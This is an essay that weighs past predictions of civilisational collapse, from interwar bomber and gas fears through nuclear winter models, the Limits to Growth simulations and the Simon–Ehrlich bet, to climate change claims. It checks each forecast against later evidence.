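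H. G. Wells is a harder case for Landau-Taylor. In his novel *The War in the Air* (1908), a war of flying machines brings down the financial system and then, within five years, the rest of civilisation. Jan Bloch, a Warsaw banker, had made a similar forecast in a nonfiction book in the 1890s. He expected modern firepower to produce a stalemate that would end in famine, bankruptcy and "the break-up of the whole social organisation" (Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers). Soldiers showed little enthusiasm for the book, but intellectuals were interested. According to 1914-1918-online's *Bloch, Jan Gotlib* (2014), their interest helped to bring about the Hague peace conference of 1899, where governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years.

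*Science and the Great War*, a lecture given during the First World War, concluded that Bloch had greatly exaggerated the danger of swift ruin. This conclusion was partly premature, because the Russian, German and Austro-Hungarian empires had fallen by the end of 1918. But Bloch had expected hunger to replace slaughter, whereas about nine million soldiers died.

By 1908, popular fiction was already describing the collapse of civilisation through war, and the idea had influenced diplomacy. But Landau-Taylor is probably right that far more people believed in it after 1918.

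### The bomber

Stanley Baldwin's speech of November 1932 is a good test case because he named the bomber specifically, and officials had already begun to quantify the threat. Baldwin was then Lord President of the Council, a cabinet post with no major duties, according to Airminded, a blog on the history of air warfare. People sometimes say mistakenly that he was prime minister at the time.

In a 1932 speech, later reprinted as *The Air Threat*, Baldwin said that any town within reach of an airfield could be bombed within five minutes of the start of a war. He told ordinary people that "the bomber will always get through". Enthusiasts for air power later quoted this to argue for more bombers, but the debate was about disarmament. Baldwin thought that only abolishing flight would remove the danger, and that this was impossible. Clement Attlee, then Labour's deputy leader, also expected unrestrained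 air warfare to wipe out civilisation, and wanted to put civil aviation under international control.

*Problems of Social Policy* (1950), Richard Titmuss's official history, describes how British planners estimated deaths by multiplying the weight of bombs they expected by the casualties each ton would cause. By 1937 they expected 60 days of bombing to kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. The Ministry of Health sent out a million burial forms. Psychiatrists advising the government expected three to four million cases of mental breakdown.

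German bombs, flying bombs and rockets killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole of the Second World War, a tenth of the number planners had expected to die in two months. Hospitals did not admit large numbers of people with mental breakdowns.

The planners were roughly right about the tonnage of bombs but greatly overestimated how many people each ton would kill. They assumed 50 casualties a ton, so their forecast of 1.8 million casualties implies 36,000 tons, and the Luftwaffe dropped at least that much on Britain in the eight months of the Blitz. Their formula implied nearly 17 deaths a ton, but the actual figure was about one.

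The planners based their estimate of 50 casualties a ton on very little evidence. In the First World War about 300 tons of bombs had fallen on Britain, causing 16 casualties a ton. But two daylight raids on London in 1917 had caused 121 a ton, among people with little warning and few shelters, and the planners gave such raids extra weight. By 1940 many people had shelters, and the government had moved about 1.5 million people, mostly children and mothers, out of the cities, though many had gone home. The Luftwaffe could not send escorted bombers to London until it had captured airfields in France. British fighters, guided by radar, then shot down so many bombers by day that the Luftwaffe attacked mostly at night, when crews often missed.

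The warnings therefore prevented some of the harm they predicted. In March 1936 a member of Parliament asked Baldwin, by then prime minister, whether better defences meant his claim was no longer true. According to Hansard's *Air defence*, he spoke of "valuable progress" and refused to give details. Robert Watson-Watt had shown the year before that radio waves could detect an aircraft, but this was secret. Other politicians kept using Baldwin's phrase, and nobody disputes it in the debates quoted in Airminded's *It's that quote again — II* (2019).

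Baldwin was right in 1932 that there was no good defence against bombers, but it didn't follow that they would destroy civilisation, even if every one got through. Later in the Second World War, Allied bombers did kill people at the rate the planners had feared. A raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed perhaps 100,000 in one night. Yet the Japanese state went on functioning, and German arms production rose until the middle of 1944.

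The exaggerated forecasts also did political harm. Fear of a sudden knock-out blow from the air was one reason the British government gave way to Hitler over Czechoslovakia in 1938. But the same fear led to the shelters and the evacuation, so it is hard to say whether Britain would have done better with a more accurate forecast.

### Why the gas attacks never came

Many people between the wars expected bombers to carry poison gas (historian Tami Davis Biddle, quoted in *Roads to the Great War*, 2025). In Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930), gas kills the whole population of Europe. Britain had handed out about 38 million gas masks by the autumn of 1938.

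Germany murdered prisoners with gas in its death camps, but neither side dropped gas on the other's cities. Fear of retaliation was probably the main reason. German chemists had discovered nerve agents that the Allies did not have, but Hitler's advisers told him that the Allies probably had them too. Gas was also less practical than high explosive and firebombs, which destroyed factories as well as killing people. It depended on the wind, and masks gave some protection against it.

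Italy sprayed mustard gas from aircraft in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas, which supports the view that fear of retaliation deterred its use elsewhere. But Germany held back partly because it was mistaken about what weapons its enemies had.

### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked his colleagues whether an atomic bomb might make the nitrogen in the air fuse, releasing enough heat to make more nitrogen fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe calculated that this was extremely unlikely, and the Manhattan Project continued.

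The fullest version of the calculation is a report that Teller wrote with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin in 1946, a year after the first test. A nuclear fire in air can spread only if fusion produces heat faster than the hot gas radiates it away. The three physicists compared the two rates:

safety factor = rate of heat loss ÷ rate of heat production

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", a 1946 Los Alamos report, examined whether a bomb could start a runaway fusion reaction in the nitrogen in the air. It calculated the ratio of the energy the reaction would lose to the energy it would produce. If this ratio is above 1, the reaction dies out. Even on pessimistic assumptions about how readily nitrogen reacts, the lowest ratio was about 1.6, at a temperature that no bomb then planned could produce in a large enough volume of air. The report concluded that a chain reaction was not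 likely, but cautioned that the argument was complicated, lacked good experimental support and needed more work.

The margin of 1.6 rested on deliberately unfavourable assumptions, so the real margin was much larger, and hundreds of later tests in the atmosphere did not ignite it. Even so, 1.6 may seem thin when all life on earth is at stake, and experts can be wrong by more than that about a bomb they designed themselves. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), draws a comparison with the Castle Bravo test of 1954. American scientists expected an explosion of about six megatons and got fifteen, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would take no useful part in the reaction. The fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

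Physicists could settle that question because, unlike Leo Szilard's warning of 1950, it did not depend on what governments would do. Szilard said on American radio that someone could surround a hydrogen bomb with a material such as cobalt, which the explosion would make radioactive. Ordinary fallout loses about 99 per cent of its intensity in two days, but radioactive cobalt takes more than five years to lose half. Szilard argued that a country with enough of it could kill everyone on earth.

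Szilard was right that the radiation would last. But wind and rain spread fallout very unevenly, and Landau-Taylor argues that covering the whole globe would be effectively impossible. No country is known to have built such a weapon for use. Many people mistook Szilard's account of what this weapon might do for a prediction about nuclear war in general.

### Prophecies and the Doomsday Clock

In an essay published in 1950, Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human life extinct, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single world government. None of the three happened. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years, by accident or design. Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the academic study of international relations, said in 1979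 that the world was moving towards a strategic nuclear war and that he did not believe anything could prevent it.

Snow and Morgenthau, like Baldwin, stated their predictions as certainties, so the outcome counts heavily against them. Russell allowed for a small exception. Snow, Morgenthau and Russell were all reasoning about politics, where they were no better able than anyone else to calculate what would happen.

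The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that Manhattan Project veterans helped to found in 1945, has published the Doomsday Clock since 1947. Midnight on the clock stands for catastrophe, but the Bulletin has not predicted when it will come. The clock began at seven minutes to midnight and stood at 17 minutes at the end of the Cold War, according to the Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight over threats from nuclear weapons* (2026). In January 2026 the Bulletin moved it forward four seconds to 85 seconds, the closest it has ever been. The Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) cites climate change, engineered microbes and AI as well as nuclear rivalry.

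Nobody can convert the Doomsday Clock's minutes into a probability, so the clock is not a forecast. It stood at seven minutes to midnight before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and the crisis was over before the Bulletin could have moved it. Taken literally, the present setting would mean that the world is about five times closer to disaster than it was then. Landau-Taylor calls the clock a way of passing off scientists' subjective feeling of doom as something more, which is a harsh but fair criticism of the numbers. The statement's list of expired treaties and new weapons is more useful than the clock because readers can check it.

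### How nuclear winter would work

By the 1980s scientists had found a way nuclear war might ruin countries that took no part in it. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress ordered, describes the chain of causes.

The flash from a nuclear explosion can set fire to things several kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires among the rubble. If there is enough to burn, these fires may merge into a firestorm, with a strong column of hot air that carries soot upwards. Rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years. The dark soot absorbs sunlight, which warms it and lifts it higher, and less light reaches the ground. The land then cools quickly, rainfall patterns change within about two weeks, and harvests fail.

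In December 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published the first full calculation of how much a nuclear war could cool the land in *Science*. They found that many wars of several thousand megatons could cool it to between −15 and −25 °C. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the oceans, which hold a great deal of heat. Three years later Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a model with oceans, winds and seasons, and found much milder cooling, which some called a nuclear autumn. They thought it could still cause famine, but that the risk of it causing human extinction was vanishingly small.

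Landau-Taylor dismisses the models as the work of activists who wanted to terrify world leaders. Sagan did campaign, and he published the findings in a popular magazine before the *Science* article appeared, but his motives do not determine whether the physics was right. Activists were also not the only people studying the question. Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, had made its own internal study by August 1983, according to a passage reposted on Ohomen171's Journey Through Life (2024).

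Two sets of fires have tested parts of the nuclear winter theory, with mixed results. In 1991 Sagan feared that burning oil wells in Kuwait would disrupt the climate across much of Asia, but the smoke stayed too low. In 2017 smoke from Canadian forest fires did reach the stratosphere. Landau-Taylor points out that it disappeared faster than models had predicted. Pengfei Yu and colleagues confirmed this in *Science* in 2019, but they also found that sunlight had lifted the smoke from 12 to 23 kilometres in two months, much as the theory predicts. Landau-Taylor does not mention this second finding. Forest smoke also contains much less black soot than smoke from a burning city might.

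### How many people might starve

Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues published the largest recent estimates of famine in *Nature Food* in 2022. They simulated how different amounts of soot would change the climate, used the results to model crops and fisheries, and estimated how many people the remaining food could not support.

| War | Warheads used | Soot in the stratosphere | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
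|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller weapons | 100 | 5 million tons | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger weapons | 500 | 47 million tons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia | 4,400 | 150 million tons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The estimate of five billion deaths that ÓhÉigeartaigh reports comes from the last row, which assumes that international trade in food stops and that farmers don't switch to hardier crops. The first assumption is plausible after such a war, though perhaps not everywhere, but the second is pessimistic.

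The bigger doubt is about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a war with 100 small weapons and found that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to remove it. Robock and others replied that Reisner's team had modelled a place with too little to burn and had stopped the simulation too soon. The two teams disagreed about how cities burn, not about what soot does in the stratosphere.

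A rough formula shows why such disagreements matter:

soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of fuel that burns × soot per ton burned × share that rises high enough

If each of the five terms were double its true value, the result would be 32 times too high, and the correct figure would be less than five million tons instead of the 150 million in the table. Underestimates would multiply in the same way.

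The National Academies' committee did not choose between the teams. It ran no models, gave no death toll and left out radioactive fallout. It found that scientists understand the climate fairly well, but know much less about how cities would burn, how many weapons governments would use and how people would respond. It also concluded that plausible wars are now far smaller than those in the studies of the 1980s. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in the last row of the table. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the committee wanted researchers to give less attention to extreme cases. Kemp and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite for climate change.

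A famine that kills billions is possible, but nobody has shown that it is likely. Landau-Taylor suggests that without one, a nuclear war could kill a hundred million people and be remembered as just another devastating war. The share of humanity killed gives this some support. The 360 million direct deaths in the table are a little over 4 per cent of the people now alive, and the Second World War killed about 3 per cent. But the deaths in a nuclear war would come within days, mostly in a few countries, which would also lose their largest cities, hospitals and governments. Those countries would probably collapse by any of the definitions, even if countries such as Brazil did not.

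### Two false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado and at other American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Someone had let data from a training exercise into the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and called off the alert after about six minutes. The air force then built a separate centre for such exercises. Seven months later, a faulty 46-cent chip caused another false alarm.

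The Soviet Union had a false alarm on 26 September 1983, three weeks after its air force had shot down a South Korean airliner and killed 269 people. Stanislav Petrov was the officer on duty at a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system showed one American missile, then four more. He had a few minutes to advise his superiors. Petrov reasoned that the United States would not begin a war with five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. He reported a malfunction, and investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

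Petrov may have saved the world in 1983, as popular accounts say he did, but he could not have launched anything himself. His superiors would have had to believe the alarm, persuade an ailing leader and act before radar showed that it was false. A routine cross-check ended the 1979 alarm. Radar provided a cross-check in 1983 too, but Petrov had to judge the alarm before that check was available.

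### Stable or lucky

John Mueller, an American political scientist, thinks people have exaggerated the nuclear danger from the beginning. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010) he argues that the great powers stayed at peace after 1945 mainly because they remembered the Second World War and were fairly content with what they had. On this view they had no wish to fight each other even with conventional weapons, so nuclear weapons changed little except government spending and how much people worried. Mueller also points to failed forecasts about the spread of the bomb. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today.

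That number is weaker evidence than it looks. Kennedy's fear helped to produce the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries promised not to build the bomb, so this may be another warning that people heeded. Mueller's claim about leaders' intentions is better supported. During the Cuban missile crisis, both leaders were looking for a way to avoid war. Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took his out of Cuba. In May 2025, India attacked air and missile bases in Pakistan that probably have nuclear roles. Both sides took steps to avoid escalation, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) by SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks the world's weapons.

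But leaders who don't want a war can still start one by mistake. Kennedy's military advisers urged him to bomb and invade Cuba without knowing that Soviet troops there already had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons. Robert McNamara, then the defence secretary, learned this about thirty years later and came to believe that luck had prevented a nuclear war. Scott Sagan searched American military records for *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found many more accidents and false warnings than the public had known about. He also argued that safety measures can themselves cause accidents, as when training data set off a false warning of a Soviet attack in 1979.

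Mueller's case is therefore strong against Morgenthau's view that politics was driving the powers to war, but much weaker against the fear of an accidental war. The false alarms are somewhat reassuring, since several things would have had to go wrong at once to cause a war. But the same alarm is far more dangerous in a crisis, when officers half expect an attack, and there have been too few serious crises to show how well the checks would work. There is a separate statistical literature on how much the absence of nuclear war since 1945 can prove.

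The number of nuclear weapons has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to 12,187 in January 2026, by SIPRI's estimate. Most of the reduction came from the United States and Russia, which still have about 83 per cent of the usable warheads. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert, ready to launch at short notice. The number of usable warheads is no longer falling. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, count about 130 more than a year earlier, and China, with around 620, is adding them fastest.

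New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits while the two countries negotiated a new one, but Donald Trump declined. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", as their governments had in 2022. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no plans for arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

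## Warnings that food and raw materials would run out, 1798 to today

Food and fuel could run out through ordinary growth, without the decision or accident needed to start a nuclear war. The people who warned of shortages could therefore support their case with arithmetic.

### Malthus and Jevons

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman, argued in 1798 that an unchecked population doubles about every 25 years, while farmers can at best add an amount equal to the original harvest in that time. After a century there would be sixteen times as many people but only five times as much food. In his account, population never gets that far ahead. When wages rise above what a family needs to live, more children survive, the extra workers bid wages down, and growth stops once wages return to that level.

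Malthus's theory predicts lasting poverty rather than collapse, and it fits much of history before 1800, including the rise in English wages after the Black Death. It was ceasing to be true just as he published it, because output was beginning to grow faster than population. Later in the nineteenth century, richer families began to have fewer children, whereas the theory implied they would have more.

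The economist William Stanley Jevons applied similar reasoning to fuel in *The Coal Question* (1865). Britain used about 84 million tons of coal in 1861, and its use was growing by 3.5 per cent a year. At that rate, Britain would use 2,607 million tons in 1961, 31 times as much. Jevons thought that deeper mines would make coal expensive, so that growth would stop and industry would move to countries where coal was cheaper, though he didn't think Britain would ever use up all its coal. He also argued that more efficient engines would not help, because cheaper power leads people to use more of it.

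British coal output peaked in 1913 at just under 290 million tons, and by 1961 it was below 200 million. Oil and gas replaced much of the coal, although Jevons had considered petroleum and thought the supply too limited. The country's last coal-fired power station closed in 2024. Jevons was right that the growth could not continue and that Britain would lose its lead, but expensive coal did not end industrial civilisation. He seems to have worried about running out of paper too. According to John Maynard Keynes, Jevons hoarded so much that his children still had some left fifty years after his death.

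### The famines expected in the 1970s

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published an article in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". As Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, explains, they fitted a formula to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates:

population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The formula's denominator reaches zero in late 2026, so the predicted population becomes infinite. The formula gives more than 26 billion people for 2020, over three times the real number. The exact day, 13 November, was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday, and the date had a margin of error of five and a half years. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, adds that von Foerster expected social or biological limits to act first. The formula is still a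 useful warning about forecasting, because a curve that had fitted two millennia of population growth stopped fitting within a few decades.

The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968), written with his wife Anne, that "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" in the 1970s whatever anyone did. He also doubted that India could feed 200 million more people by 1980. India has since added more than 900 million people and become the world's largest exporter of rice.

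The sudden mass starvation that Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) did not happen. Famines have killed perhaps ten million people in the nearly sixty years since, mostly where war or government policy kept food from those who needed it. The Ehrlichs later pointed out that hunger kills many more people by weakening children, who then die of ordinary diseases. But children were dying this way long before 1968, and the share who do has fallen.

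Better evidence was available to him. In 1966 India had imported 18,000 tons of seed for a short-stemmed wheat that the plant breeder Norman Borlaug had developed in Mexico. Ordinary wheat falls over if a farmer gives it enough fertiliser to produce a heavy head of grain, but this kind stays upright. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tons in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Birth rates also fell worldwide, from around five children per woman in the late 1960s to a little over two today.

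The remedies did harm too. Ehrlich wanted to end food aid to countries he thought beyond saving, including India, and he supported compulsory sterilisation there. In the year 1976–77, India's government sterilised about eight million people, many under pressure. The government had its own reasons, independent of Ehrlich's book, but the belief that disaster was certain made such measures easier to defend.

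### How World3 worked

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, used a computer model of the world instead of a single growth curve. The Club of Rome, a private group concerned with global problems, commissioned the study from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

The model, World3, tracks five main quantities: population, industrial capital (factories and machines), food, non-renewable resources and pollution. *The Limits to Growth and the limits to computer modeling* (Hayes, 2012) compares it to a set of tanks joined by pipes. Each tank holds a stock, such as people or farmland, and the levels in other tanks control the valves on its pipes.

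Two feedback loops drive growth in the model. More people have more children, and more factories make more of the goods needed to build factories. Deaths and worn-out machinery counteract this growth. Other loops link the sectors. If population rises faster than food, each person has less to eat and more people die, but hunger also leads society to invest in tractors and fertiliser. Farms and factories both pollute, which shortens lives and reduces harvests. As incomes rise, families want fewer children, because children no longer work on the farm and cost more to educate. In the model, this takes a generation or two to have its full effect.

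Some of the model's roughly one hundred links were based on good data, but others were guesses. The team had almost no information about how global pollution affects life expectancy, so they assumed that a tenfold increase would have little effect and a hundredfold increase a large one. The model also includes only one type of resource and one class of long-lasting pollutant, and it doesn't distinguish between countries.

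In the "standard run", which assumes no great change in human behaviour, industry collapses because it uses up its raw materials. As the best mines run out, extraction takes a larger share of capital. Suppose industry has 100 units of capital and loses 7 a year to wear. Every three units used in manufacturing produce one unit of goods a year, and 30 per cent of those goods become new capital. While mining ties up 5 units, the other 95 produce 9.5 units of new capital a year, more than the 7 lost, so industry grows. Once mining ties up 50 units, the other 50 produce only 5, and industry shrinks. Farms then run short of fertiliser and hospitals run short of supplies, but population keeps rising for a while because of the delays, which makes the later rise in deaths worse.

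Doubling the stock of resources does not prevent collapse. The standard run begins with enough for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. If use grows by a fraction *g* each year, a stock that would last *S* years at a constant rate lasts only

ln(1 + *gS*) ÷ *g* years

If use grows by 4 per cent a year, a supply that would last 250 years at a constant rate of use runs out in 60 years, and twice that supply runs out in 76. In the model, the extra growth that the larger supply allows also produces enough pollution to cause the collapse, in place of resource shortages.

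### What the authors predicted

The team wrote that their graphs were "not exact predictions" for any particular year, and they left the numbers off the vertical axes for this reason. They compared their work to throwing a ball. Anyone can say that it will rise and then fall, but working out where it will land takes far more information. But they also wrote that, without major change, population and industrial growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest", which means by 2072.

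*The Limits to Growth* did not predict that resources would run out by 1990, though critics often say it did. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, traces the mistake to a 1972 review and notes that even the United Nations Environment Programme repeated it. The book has a table of how long known reserves would last if use kept growing, with 20 years for oil, but its model runs assumed much larger stocks.

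The update that three of the original authors published in 1992 is easier to check. *Lethal Model 2* (Nordhaus, 1992) reports that food per person in the update's baseline scenario peaks in 1994 and falls by 40 per cent over the next thirty years. Food supply per person has instead risen by more than a tenth. The update did not present this scenario as a forecast either, but a baseline that misses by that much is a poor guide to the path the world was on.

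### Comparing the model with data

Herrington compared four scenarios from the 2004 version of World3 with data up to about 2020. For each of ten variables, such as population and pollution, she counted which scenario came closest, allowing ties:

| Scenario | What it assumes | What happens | Closest fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Past trends continue | Collapse from lack of resources | 4 |
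| Doubled resources | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Exceptionally fast innovation as well | Decline without collapse | 7 |
| Stabilised world | Smaller families and a limit on industrial output as well | Population and welfare level off | 3 |

The best-fitting scenario has no collapse in it, though news reports took the result as confirmation that civilisation was on course for one. The counts are also weak evidence for any of the four scenarios because, as Herrington points out, they barely diverge before 2020. Data from before then can hardly show which one the world is following, and a model that matches sixty years of growth may still be wrong about what ends it.

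Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, went further and adjusted the model itself. They used a computer to vary 35 of its settings, one at a time, to bring it closer to eight sets of data. This cut the average error by 18 per cent. In the adjusted model, industry still collapsed between 2024 and 2030 for lack of resources.

A closer fit is not surprising with so many settings to adjust, and some of the new values make no sense. The share of working-age people in the labour force came out at 1.02, which would mean more workers than people of working age. The fit for food and for human welfare got worse. Nebel and colleagues warn against relying on the timing, and say the model's relationships may not hold once a decline begins. The pandemic caused most of the fall in the UN's index of human development that they thought might be an early sign of decline,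 and the index has since passed its old peak. World industrial production was still growing in 2025.

Berndt Warm's *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* (2026) uses annual motor vehicle production as a proxy for industrial output. *Limits to Growth Update*, a summary of this work, describes the resulting decline as later and more gradual than in World3. Vehicle production has been roughly flat since 2017, but the COVID-19 pandemic and a shortage of computer chips explain part of that, and people can buy fewer cars without industry running short of anything.

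The Club of Rome's successors have largely moved away from warning of sudden collapse. Earth4All's *Activity Report* (2026) describes two scenarios to 2100, "Too Little Too Late" and "The Giant Leap". In the worse one, according to Nebel and colleagues, social tension rises and well-being declines, but without the sharp falls in the 1972 scenarios. A review summarised in ICREA's *50 years after the Limits to Growth report* finds growing evidence that endless growth is incompatible with the planet's well-being. That may be right, but it is a much weaker claim than a forecast that industry will collapse within a decade.

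### Whether technology can keep up

Nordhaus, an economist, objected that World3 left out continuing technological progress and gave industry no way to replace a scarce material with a plentiful one. He showed how much this matters with a simple model in which living standards rise as long as technology improves faster than

0.2 × population growth + 0.1 × the yearly fall in resource use

The weights are the shares of income that go to land and resources together (20 per cent) and to resources alone (10 per cent). If population grows by 1 per cent a year and resource use falls by 0.5 per cent, technology must improve by 0.25 per cent a year. In rich countries it had improved by 1 to 2 per cent.

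The modellers could reply that their comprehensive technology scenario includes rapid progress, about 4 per cent a year in the 2004 version, and that output still declines because the technology becomes too expensive. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) argues that the design of the scenarios makes every path based on growth end in collapse. eoinaldo, in *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, adds that World3 also predicts collapse if it starts in 1600 or 1800. If so, the model leaves out something that rescued earlier societies, and its users need a reason to think that the same thing will not rescue later ones.

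Nordhaus's calculation also has a weakness, because it assumes that machines and labour can always replace resources, however scarce. If every unit of output needs some minimum amount of a material that is running out, output must eventually fall with the supply. Nordhaus accepted this, and wrote that prices can signal an absolute shortage but cannot prevent one. He concluded that theory could not settle the argument without evidence on how much the scarcity of land and resources slows growth, how population responds to rising incomes, and how easily labour and machines can replace what is scarce.

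### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

The economist Julian Simon thought that human ingenuity would keep making materials cheaper, and in 1980 he offered to bet on it. Donella Meadows describes the terms in a later column. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and worked out how much of each $200 would buy. If the same metals cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference. If they cost less, Ehrlich would. All five prices fell. The metals that had cost $1,000 now cost about $424, and Ehrlich owed $576.07. He said the bet meant nothing, and compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says how well things are going as he passes the tenth floor.

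Simon was also lucky with the dates of the bet. Metals were expensive in 1980 after the commodity boom of the 1970s, a recession then cut demand, and in 1985 a cartel that had been holding up the price of tin ran out of money. Kiel and colleagues (2010) checked the years since 1900 and found that Simon would have won in only 38.4 per cent of them. Ehrlich's side would have done best from 1998 to 2008.

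Ten years is too short to test whether raw materials are running out. Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* reports a calculation by the researcher Hannah Ritchie for 1900 to 2022. The winner varied by decade, but the prices of the five metals changed little over the whole period. Simon was therefore wrong to expect steadily falling prices. But the result is worse for Ehrlich, because miners produced more than forty times as much copper in 2022 as in 1900, and average incomes rose more than sixfold, which made the metals much more affordable.

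### Why the shortages did not come

When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives users a reason to use less of it and mining companies a reason to look for more. Telephone companies replaced copper wire with glass fibre. "Reserves" are the deposits that companies have found and can profitably extract, so the figure grows as they search. *The Limits to Growth* listed world oil reserves of 455 billion barrels. People have since burned about three times that much, and known reserves are now around 1,700 billion barrels.

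Sometimes the warning itself led to the invention. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes told the British Association that wheat-eating nations would run short of bread within a few decades, as the Chilean nitrate they used for fertiliser ran out. He called on chemists to make fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air, and by 1913 a German factory was doing so.

These responses depend on people having to pay for what they use up. Nobody owned the cod off Newfoundland, so a fisherman who left fish in the sea to breed was only leaving them for someone else to catch. The stock collapsed, and when Canada closed the fishery in 1992, about 30,000 people lost their work.

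Pollution has the same problem. Spodek's *Finally, a critic of Limits to Growth who may have actually read the book* quotes a critic of *The Limits to Growth* who blamed pollution on a flaw in the price system that lets factories and drivers dump waste without paying for the damage. Palladium credits industry with solving the pollution problems of the 1970s, but also reports that governments made companies install the equipment. Chemical companies replaced the gases that damaged the ozone layer under an international treaty, not because the gases had become scarce.

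Nordhaus worked out what happens when a pollutant builds up and becomes catastrophic above some level *P*\*. If nature removes a fraction *a* of the stock each year and each unit of output adds *v* to it, the largest output that can continue indefinitely is

*Y*\* = *aP*\* ÷ *v*

Only cleaner production, meaning a lower *v*, can raise this limit. He supposed, as an illustration, that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would be catastrophic. On that assumption, emissions could safely stay at 7.5 billion tons of carbon a year, a quarter more than in 1992. Fossil fuels now release more than 10 billion. Later research makes the outlook worse, because nature does not remove carbon dioxide in the steady way he assumed, and temperatures will stop rising only when net emissions fall to about zero. In 2025, carbon taxes and permit schemes covered only about 28 per cent of the world's emissions.

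### Climate change and claims of collapse

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, published its latest full set of projections between 2021 and 2023. Its best estimates are that by the end of the century the world will be 1.4 °C warmer than in the late nineteenth century if emissions fall very fast, and 4.4 °C warmer if they rise very high. It expects climate change to put between 8 million and 80 million more people at risk of hunger in 2050. It also expects more deadly heat, rising seas and the loss of many species. These are grave harms, but the IPCC does not project that civilisation will collapse.

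Roger Hallam, a founder of the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion, told the BBC in 2019 that science predicted the deaths of six billion people this century. No IPCC report predicts this. In Palladium, Landau-Taylor rightly calls fears of an uninhabitable planet baseless, but also calls the effects of several degrees of warming moderate, which is too reassuring about the upper end of the IPCC's range. According to CBS News' *Climate change pushed Earth to its limits in 2026* (2026), researchers found several of the planet's "vital signs" at record extremes this year. Such records show that the hazard is growing, but not how well societies will cope with it.

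The argument for still studying collapse is that the best estimates leave out some of the risks. The climate may respond more strongly than expected. Kemp and colleagues warn that by 2070 about two billion people could live in places as hot as the hottest parts of the Sahara, compared with about 30 million now, and that crop failures, migration and conflict could make one another worse. A small chance of disaster can also account for much of the expected loss. Suppose warming has a 90 per cent chance of costing 2 per cent of world income, a 9 per cent chance of costing 10 per cent and a 1 per cent chance of costing 90 per cent. The expected loss is 3.6 per cent of world income, and a quarter of that comes from the 1 per cent chance.

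Burgess and colleagues object that researchers already rely too much on extreme scenarios, in which the world burns far more coal than now seems likely. But moderate emissions could also cause very high warming if the climate is unusually sensitive to them, so researchers can study such warming without assuming that much coal use.

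## Warnings that led to action: gene splicing, the ozone layer, the year 2000 bug and mirror life

If governments keep global warming moderate, some people will say there was never much to worry about. Because of this preparedness paradox, some warnings recorded as failures may have helped prevent the harm they predicted.

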